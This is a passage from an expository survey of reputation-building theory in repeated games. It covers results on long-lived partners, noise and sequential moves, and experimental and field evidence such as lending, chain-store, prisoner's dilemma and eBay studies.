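There is a 0.1% chance that the builder is committed to working. A series of short-run partners would eventually join a builder that always worked, so a patient builder could secure a payoff of almost 2. But with one long-lived partner, there is an equilibrium in which the builder always works, the partner joins only when a public coin toss comes up heads, and each gets an average payoff of 1. This is an equilibrium whenever both discount factors are at least 0.99 and the builder is at least as patient as the partner.

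When the coin comes up tails, the partner could gain 2 by joining, but it stays away because it fears that a normal builder would punish it afterwards. Since it never joins on tails, it never finds out what the builder would do. Wolitzky describes the general problem similarly. A long record of good conduct convinces the audience that it will continue as long as the audience keeps behaving as it has, but not that it would continue if the audience changed its behaviour.

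Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, studied games where the builder's favourite commitment already holds the other player to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the builder could force on it. The other player then has nothing worse to fear and may as well choose its best response. If the builder is patient enough, it gets at least its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

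The chain-store game qualifies because a rival that is sure the incumbent will fight stays out and gets 0, and the incumbent cannot push the rival's payoff any lower. The product-choice game does not qualify, because high effort gives a customer 3, while a firm that shirked could hold the customer to 1.

Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas (1996), in *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, found the highest payoff that a possible commitment to one fixed action can guarantee a player in general games. This guarantee is usually lower than Fudenberg and Levine's. As Celentani and colleagues describe it, the player building a reputation has to allow for the response it likes least among those that give the other player at least its minimax payoff. In the product-choice game, a long-lived customer could respond to high effort by always buying the cheap product, which still gives the customer 2. High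 effort therefore guarantees the firm only 0, and the firm can be sure only of the 1 it gets by shirking.

### Failure when both sides want the same thing

Perhaps the most surprising failure occurs in a game with no conflict. Two players each choose between two actions, and both get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Each player may be committed to B. Wolitzky reports a 1997 theorem by Cripps and Thomas that if the players are patient enough and the chance of commitment is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. The failure is surprising because it seems that either player could bring about coordination by choosing B until the other followed.

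Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) explain in *Reputation with Long Run Players* how Cripps and Thomas's construction works when only one player may be committed. For a long initial phase, the audience chooses the wrong action. A normal builder nearly always chooses B but occasionally chooses the other action. If the audience switches to B in a round when the builder chooses the other action, the builder reveals that it is normal, and play moves to an equilibrium that gives the audience almost nothing from then on.

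A small risk of this is enough to deter a patient audience. At δ = 0.999, coordination in every later round is worth 999 to the audience, so near the end of the phase a chance of about one in a thousand of losing it cancels the gain of 1 from coordinating today. But if a normal builder departs from B only once in a thousand rounds, each choice of B raises its reputation by only about 0.1%, and doubling a small reputation takes roughly 700 rounds. With more patient players, a smaller risk is enough, so the reputation grows more slowly and the initial phase lasts longer. This is why patience does not help the builder here.

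### What restores the guarantee

Celentani and colleagues found that noise can solve the problem. In their model, the builder sees only an imperfect signal of what the partner chose, and every signal is possible whatever the partner does. The builder therefore sometimes rewards or punishes the partner by mistake. From these mistakes, the partner can learn how the builder reacts to every kind of behaviour, including behaviour the partner has never tried, and can then respond to the builder's whole strategy.

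A reputation can be worth more against a long-lived partner than against short-run ones. Consider a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. Short-run opponents would always defect, so the builder could get no more than 0, whatever its reputation. A long-lived partner will cooperate if the builder rewards it enough. The builder does best by alternating between cooperating and defecting while the partner always cooperates. Without errors, this would give the builder an average of 1.5 and the partner 0. If each player's chosen action goes wrong 1% of the time, a very patient builder can secure close to 1.48 against a patient partner.

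This result requires the builder to be much more patient than the partner. Celentani and colleagues suggest thinking of one builder who deals with many partners, each of whom meets the builder only occasionally. The result also requires the partner to consider a wide range of commitment types possible, including types that reward and punish. The less noise there is, the more patient the builder has to be, because informative mistakes become rarer.

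A builder who is much more patient than the other player does not need noise if the possible types are suitable. Wolitzky cites a 1997 result by Evans and Thomas in which the builder might be a type that punishes the other player for failing to give the best response to the builder's favourite action. A normal builder can imitate this type, and the fear of punishment, which supported the bad equilibria, now eventually leads the other player to do what the builder wants.

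When both players are equally patient, noise in what the builder sees can still help the builder. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, study games where the other player's best response to some fixed action gives the builder the highest payoff it could hope for, as in the common-interest game. If the builder might be committed to that action, it can secure nearly that payoff once both players are patient enough, even if the noise is very small. For a wider class of games, the builder has to imitate a much more complicated type that keeps reviewing the other player's record and punishes that player if the record is too poor.

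Another remedy is to let the players move in turn. In the common-interest game, suppose the builder sees the other player's choice before making its own. If the other player switches to B, the builder can choose B too, which earns it 1 immediately and improves its reputation. Punishing the switch would earn it 0 and reveal that it is normal, so the threat that supported the bad equilibrium is no longer credible. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008) show that a patient builder secures almost 1, as long as other commitment types are unlikely enough.

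The same paper applies this to games where each side may be committed and the two sides want different things. For example, two players may both prefer to coordinate, but one way of coordinating pays the first player 2 and the second 1, and the other pays the reverse. At first, each may insist on its own favourite, so both get 0. As the time between rounds shrinks, play approaches a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's. It ends when one player gives in and accepts 1 in every later round, while the other gets 2.

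## Do people build reputations as the theory predicts?

In a real market, researchers can't observe a borrower's type or what lenders believe about it, so a long run of repaid loans could reflect honesty, imitation or habit. In experiments, they can create the types themselves. They set some participants' payoffs so that honesty or toughness earns them the most, tell everyone how common these participants are, and watch what the others do. They can then test whether people with normal payoffs imitate the commitment type, whether audiences update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and whether a change in payoffs shifts behaviour in the predicted direction. Experiments have supported the prediction about imitation much better than the one about changes in payoffs.

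### A lending game

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), each borrower faced eight lenders in turn. Each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier lenders and decided whether to make a loan. If the lender made one, the borrower either repaid it or defaulted. The table gives the payoffs, in an experimental currency, for the sessions where one borrower in three was honest.

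| Outcome | Lender | Normal borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender gains by lending only if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 79%. In a single encounter, every normal borrower would default. If one borrower in three were honest, the chance of repayment would be only a third, too low to justify a loan.

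The calculation for eight rounds is the same as in the chain-store game, with 11/14 in place of b. The first four lenders should always lend. Normal borrowers should repay the first three loans and then default more and more often. From the fifth round, a lender who has seen only repayments should be indifferent between lending and not lending, and lend with probability 64%.

| Round | Chance that a normal borrower repays | The same with a homemade prior of 17% |
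|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 65% | 86% |
| 6 | 58% | 58% |
| 7 | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% |

Participants played the eight-round game dozens of times with changing opponents. After many repetitions, their behaviour roughly resembled the equilibrium. Normal borrowers repaid in early rounds and defaulted in late ones, which is hard to explain unless they were imitating honest borrowers. But they repaid more often and started defaulting later than the theory predicts.

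Camerer and Weigelt suggested that lenders may have come to the experiment already expecting some borrowers with normal payoffs to act honestly, in addition to those whom the experimenters paid to be honest. They called the expected share of such people the homemade prior and estimated it at 17%. Combined with a one in three chance of a borrower being paid to be honest, this raises the lenders' starting belief that a borrower is honest to about 45%, so normal borrowers can safely repay for one more round, as the last column shows.

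The estimate was close to 17% both when a third of borrowers were honest and when a tenth were. Camerer and Weigelt then ran new sessions with no induced honest borrowers and again estimated about 17%. This looked like strong support because the same number fit all three sets of sessions.

The estimate of a 17% homemade prior rested on little data, however. A prior of that size changes the predictions only for the fourth and fifth rounds, and as David Schmidt (1994) points out in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, Camerer and Weigelt inferred it from the first round in which many borrowers defaulted. They might have reached a different estimate from the other rounds.

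### What happened when the payoffs changed

A model with an adjustable prior can fit many patterns after the fact, but predicting how behaviour will change when the experimenter alters the game is harder. Neral and Ochs (1992) tested this in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* with a six-round version of the lending game. They first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, then reduced a normal borrower's payoff from defaulting.

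The theory predicts that borrowers will default just as often when defaulting pays less. Each side mixes its actions at a rate that keeps the other indifferent, so the borrower's repayment rate depends only on what the lender stands to gain or lose, which the experimenters had not changed. Most people would instead expect borrowers to default less and lenders to lend more.

Lenders should become less willing to lend if the payoff from defaulting falls. With the original payoffs, a normal borrower gives up 90 by repaying and gains 140 if the next lender makes a loan, so a lender who is unsure should lend with probability 90/140, or 64%. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, the borrower would give up only 40 to gain 90, and the probability would fall to 40/90, or 44%. At a higher rate of lending, borrowers would prefer repaying to defaulting and would stop mixing between the two.

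With the original payoffs, Neral and Ochs got results much like Camerer and Weigelt's. When they lowered the payoff from default, both predictions failed. Behaviour responded to the change, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

The two experiments differed in other ways. Neral and Ochs's borrowers faced the same lender in all six rounds, and the experimenters repaid loans automatically on behalf of honest borrowers. A lender who expects to play the next round has some reason to lend just to find out whether the borrower repays. But both halves of Neral and Ochs's experiment used these rules, so the rules alone can't explain why the change in payoffs didn't have the effect the theory predicts.

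The replication index kept by FORRT, an open-science project, lists Neral and Ochs's experiment as a failed replication of Kreps and Wilson's chain-store paper. That label is a little misleading, because the pattern of early repayment and late default did reappear, but players did not respond to new payoffs as the theory predicts. The most damaging result in this literature still rests largely on this one experiment. FORRT's entry on *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* records no attempt to repeat it, though FORRT warns that one may exist outside the index.

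### How stable is the homemade prior?

David Schmidt went back to the data from both experiments and estimated the homemade prior from all the rounds instead of one. He left out the first third of each session, when participants were still learning the game, and allowed for occasional random choices.

| Experiment | Homemade prior, all sessions together | Range across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Weigelt, no honest borrowers | 20% | 19% to 55% |
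| Camerer and Weigelt, 10% honest | 19% | 9% to 31% |
| Camerer and Weigelt, 33% honest | 7% | 7% to 21% |
| Neral and Ochs, original payoffs | 6% | 5% to 11% |
| Neral and Ochs, lower payoff from default | 30% | 27% to 33% |

The estimate is no longer constant at 17%. The two sets of sessions with matching payoffs give similar estimates, 7% and 6%, which is reassuring about the method. But reducing the payoff from default raises the estimate fivefold, and the ranges in the last column don't overlap.

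One can still defend the idea of a homemade prior. Some people will repay if cheating would earn them 40 more but not if it would earn them 90 more. A smaller temptation should therefore produce more honest borrowers, and lenders who understand this should start out more trusting. This is a reasonable explanation of the last two rows of the table, but it gives up what made the original result impressive, because the prior is no longer a fixed number that an experimenter can use across games. Without a separate measurement of how many people are honest at each level of temptation, the theory can't predict how the new payoffs will affect behaviour.

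Schmidt's results do support reputation building in a broader sense. He also fitted a model in which lenders and borrowers choose with fixed probabilities, regardless of what has happened. It had more parameters than the models with homemade priors but fitted much worse, so participants were clearly responding to the record and to the number of rounds left. In the sessions without induced honest borrowers, a theory with no homemade prior predicts no lending at all in equilibrium, and it fitted worse than tossing a coin for every decision would have.

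### Fighting off rivals

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game itself in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. A monopolist faced eight entrants in turn. A weak monopolist earned 300 if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it shared the market and 70 if it fought. An entrant earned 95 by staying out, 150 from sharing and 80 from a fight. The incentives are the same size as in the lending game. A weak monopolist loses 90 by fighting instead of sharing and gains 140 by deterring an entrant, and an entrant should stay out only if the chance of a fight is above 11/14.

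Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experimenters had included some strong monopolists, who always do better by fighting. When there were no strong monopolists, everyone had been told the payoffs, so Selten's backward induction should have applied in full, but it did not describe what people did. Several detailed predictions of the hidden-type model also failed, and Schmidt reports that adding a homemade prior like Camerer and Weigelt's would not fix these failures.

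Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, used the same payoffs to test whether people fight more when they have more entrants to deter. Princeton participants played against either four or eight entrants, and one defender in three was committed to fighting. The theory predicts that with eight entrants, nobody will enter in the first four rounds, and if any of the first three did enter, an uncommitted defender would always fight. With four entrants, it predicts that the first will enter and an uncommitted defender will fight back only 53% of the time.

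Early in the game, defenders facing four entrants fought about as readily as those facing eight. Defenders fought early entrants less than the equilibrium predicts and late entrants more. Their play moved closer to the prediction as they gained experience, but some continued to play poorly.

Part of the excess toughness in late rounds could come from the procedure. Defenders had to choose their response to entry before they knew whether the entrant would come in. As in Trockel's version of the game, a defender who expected the entrant to stay out lost nothing by choosing to fight.

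The games also make predation very easy, since the monopolist only has to pick "fight" or "share". Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) argue that such extreme simplification limits how far the results apply to real markets. In experiments where sellers set their own prices, predatory pricing has been rare or unreliable, so it isn't clear how often people would discover the strategy if it weren't given as an option.

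### Do audiences draw the right conclusions?

The theory's easier prediction about the audience is that a lapse makes people less trusting or less afraid, and it does. Tingley and Walter found that entrants who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to enter than those who had not, so defenders benefited from building a reputation for toughness.

Exactly how much lending falls after a default is harder to predict. In the standard model, no lender should lend again, but lenders in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment occasionally did. They may have thought the default was a mistake, which is reasonable when people are clicking through many rounds.

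Schmidt worked out an equilibrium in which everyone allows for such mistakes. Suppose lenders start out believing there is a 44% chance that the borrower is honest, and think that about one action in eighteen is the opposite of what the player intended. A repayment in the first round raises the belief only to 47%, and a default lowers it to 26% instead of zero. After a default, the next lender should still lend about 30% of the time. The borrower can win back trust, so reputations are less fragile than in Kreps and Wilson's game.

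The forgiving model with a homemade prior did not fit the data better than the simpler model, in which lenders never forgive a default. At the 5% significance level, the results of 11 of the 15 sessions rejected the forgiving model, while only 4 rejected the simpler one. Lenders did make loans that the simpler model rules out, but apparently not in the pattern that a careful allowance for mistakes would produce.

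In Kreps and Wilson's model, a single long-run opponent should behave like a series of short-run ones. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* reports experiments that compared the two in chain-store and buyer-seller games. Long-run opponents challenged the reputation builder significantly more often than short-run ones did.

The paper attributes this result to how the builders behaved. In equilibrium, builders have to randomise, which limits how much anyone can learn from watching them. Actual builders were more predictable, so finding out how one of them reacts was more valuable than the theory predicts. A long-run opponent can use that information in later rounds, while a short-run opponent would bear the loss from a test that benefits only its successors. On this account, the audience departs from the equilibrium because it is responding sensibly to the builders it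 actually faces.

Experimenters have also asked participants what they believe. In the trust and entry games covered by *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), the stated beliefs were extremely accurate and showed none of the overconfidence that psychologists often find. This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that people use Bayes' rule, because someone who has played the same eight-round game fifty times can predict a default in round seven from memory, without thinking about the borrower's type.

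### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model of Kreps and colleagues by changing what players could believe about their opponents. Mutual cooperation paid each player 7 and mutual defection paid 4. A player who defected on a cooperator got 12, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone played 200 rounds, under one of four conditions:

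- Partners played 20 games of ten rounds each, with the same opponent throughout a game.
- Strangers met a different opponent in every round, so they had no chance to build a reputation.
- A third group played like the partners, but each game had a 50% chance of being against a computer that followed tit-for-tat.
- A fourth group did the same with only a one in a thousand chance of meeting the computer.

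Partners cooperated more than strangers, and their cooperation collapsed near the end of each game. When the opponent was quite likely to be a tit-for-tat computer, cooperation lasted longer, which is the direction the theory predicts. Adding a tiny chance of playing against a computer changed little, perhaps because people already thought there was a larger chance that a human opponent would cooperate. They had some reason to think so, since even strangers sometimes cooperated with people they would not meet in the next round.

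Average behaviour can fit the theory better than individual behaviour does. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) saw a similar decline in cooperation over ten-round games, but only about a quarter of individuals played in a way that fitted reputation building. Overall, people also cooperated more than the model allows. According to Tingley and Walter, Cooper and colleagues thought that a mixture of concern for reputation, altruism and limited reasoning would explain more of the data than any one of these alone.

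Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one to find out why cooperation grows with experience in some studies and shrinks in others. They found that early cooperation depends heavily on how risky it is. The measure of risk assumes that the opponent either cooperates conditionally, as in tit-for-tat, or always defects. It is the lowest probability of facing a conditional cooperator at which conditional cooperation is worth trying.

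With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs and ten rounds, two conditional cooperators earn 70 each. A player who always defects earns 48 against a conditional cooperator and 40 against another defector, while a conditional cooperator earns 36 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above 4/26, or about 15%. With the same payoffs but only four rounds, the chance must be above 50%. Players cooperate more at the start when this threshold is low, a difference that backward induction gives no reason to expect.

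Later play looks more like backward induction. With experience, people settle on a simple plan of cooperating until a certain round, as long as the other player does, and then defecting. Over repeated games, the round in which they first defect moves earlier. A model with a fixed share of tit-for-tat types would explain why players cooperate at first and defect at the end, but it doesn't obviously explain why defection starts earlier from one game to the next. Slow learning does explain this, because each player finds out that defecting one round before the others earns more, and then the others find out too. Simulations by Embrey and colleagues suggest that this process can be very slow, so cooperation may survive far longer than any experiment lasts.

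### Stubborn bargainers and honest mechanics

In bargaining, too, people imitate the types they are told about. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model by having participants state demands and then wait for someone to concede. In some sessions, a participant might be matched with a computer that always made the same large demand and never gave way. Human players in those sessions copied that demand, as the theory predicts.

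Some players opened by asking for no more than the computer's demand would leave them, a strategy that the simplest version of the theory omits. When they met an aggressive bargainer, the two sides agreed at once. Such players make stubbornness more rewarding, since an aggressive bargainer can sometimes win without fighting a war of attrition.

The evidence on bad reputation points against the theory. In Ely and Välimäki's model, a well-meaning mechanic does needless tune-ups to avoid looking dishonest, and customers who foresee this stay away. In *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) let short-run players see a long-run player's past choices in some sessions but not others. In theory, a visible record should help the long-run player in some of the games they used and hurt that player in others.

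A visible record seldom did harm, but it also helped less than the theory predicts where it was supposed to help. When protecting a reputation meant hurting the current partner, players usually put the partner first. This undermines the first step in the argument for collapse. If most honest mechanics would fit a new engine when the car needs one, whatever it does to their record, motorists have no reason to stay away. The logic may still hold for people who care more about their careers than about the customer. Laboratory games also last only minutes, while a reputation for honest work can be worth decades of income.

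### Could something simpler explain the results?

People seem to repay loans and cooperate partly to protect their reputations, not just because they are decent. The best evidence comes from the last few rounds. Borrowers in the lending game rarely defaulted early but usually defaulted in the last two rounds if a lender still trusted them. Someone who simply dislikes cheating would dislike it as much in round eight as in round two. The gap between partners and strangers in Andreoni and Miller's experiment is also hard to explain by decency alone.

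Defenders of the theory can go further and argue that the existence of decent people supports it. A normal borrower can imitate an honest type only if lenders think that type might exist, and real altruists make that belief reasonable. Schmidt tested a version of this claim by requiring the lenders' homemade prior to equal the actual share of normal borrowers who behaved as if they were honest. The data did not reject this restriction in 11 of the 15 sessions, so lenders' beliefs about how many normal borrowers would act honestly may have been about right.

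This reply is a good answer to the question of whether people imitate. It is weaker as a defence of the whole theory, because a researcher who can choose the share of altruists after seeing the results can explain many different results. Measuring the share first solves this problem. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* did so with one-shot games, where nobody has a reputation to protect, and then analysed about 25,000 decisions from 28 sessions of eight-round games.

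Its main purpose was to test a rival account based on learning, in which short-run players have no theory about types. They gradually favour choices that have worked well, judging by what the current borrower has done so far and what borrowers did at the same stage of earlier games. Most long-run players understand this and "teach" them, repaying loans or fighting entrants early to influence how those players choose later. The teacher gives up money now for a better response later, as in Kreps and Wilson's model, but nobody needs to calculate a posterior probability or randomise at exactly the right rate.

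The teaching model fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model with hidden types and noisy choices, and both did far better than chance. Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, later allowed some long-run players to be short-sighted as well. On Camerer and Weigelt's data, the teaching model correctly predicted 76% of choices in games not used to fit it, compared with 72% for the equilibrium model. The equilibrium model reached 72% only with a homemade prior of 91%, which amounts to assuming that nearly all borrowers like to repay. It therefore missed the sharp rise in defaults in the last two rounds, which the teaching model captured.

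The stronger argument for learning is that behaviour keeps changing with experience, since a gap of four percentage points wouldn't settle much by itself. Players who had worked out the equilibrium from the rules would not have needed practice, but Camerer and Weigelt's participants needed many repetitions to approach it, and Tingley and Walter's defenders fought more often as they became familiar with the game.

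Limited foresight explains some of the remaining errors. A defender who looks only two or three rounds ahead sees nearly the same situation at the start of a game whether there are four entrants or eight, which would account for Tingley and Walter's most awkward result. They also found that some participants cared less about maximising their earnings and passed up chances to deter entry. Attitudes to risk may also matter. Tingley and Walter cite Camerer and Weigelt's point that risk-averse entrants would stay out more often than the standard calculation implies, which would give weak defenders more reason to resist.

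These explanations conflict with the theory less than they seem to. Teaching, altruism and short foresight can all affect behavior in the same group of people, and defaults surge at the end of a game only if at least some players are thinking ahead.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser, Swanson and Lockwood (2006) ran a controlled experiment in a real market. An established dealer in vintage postcards, with a long record of good feedback, sold matched lots under his own name and under new seller identities with little feedback. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for lots sold under his own name. One or two negative reports on a new identity had no detectable effect on what buyers paid.

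Because the same person supplied the same kind of goods under every name, the premium can't reflect better postcards or faster delivery. Buyers may think that a seller with thousands of good reports is probably an honest type, or that any seller with such a record has too much to lose by cheating. Either belief would raise the price, but the second is reputation in the looser sense, which needs no hidden type. The experiment also provides evidence only about buyers, since the dealer was honest under every name and wasn't deciding whether to build a reputation or exploit one.

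The historical evidence on predation has a similar gap, because evidence that a firm fought its rivals does not by itself show that it fought for its reputation. After the Sugar Trust formed in the United States, the American Sugar Refining Company responded to some new rivals with predatory prices, but only when this cost it relatively little. The clearest result was that it could buy entrants and small competitors more cheaply. The low prices may also have discouraged others from building new refineries. But a firm could want to buy its rivals cheaply even if no later rival ever heard about the price war.

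Researchers in international relations disagree about whether reputations matter between states. Tingley and Walter list studies finding that governments known for honesty negotiate more effectively and borrow on better terms, and that governments known for toughness deter separatists. Other studies they list find that leaders care about looking resolute but that looking resolute has no visible effect on their opponents. Their own experiment suggests one reason these findings differ. Reputation building was weaker against early entrants than against late ones, so a historian who looked at the first few crises in a series might find little sign of it, while one who looked at later crises might find a good deal. Tingley and Walter caution that students in a laboratory are a poor guide to how heads of state behave.
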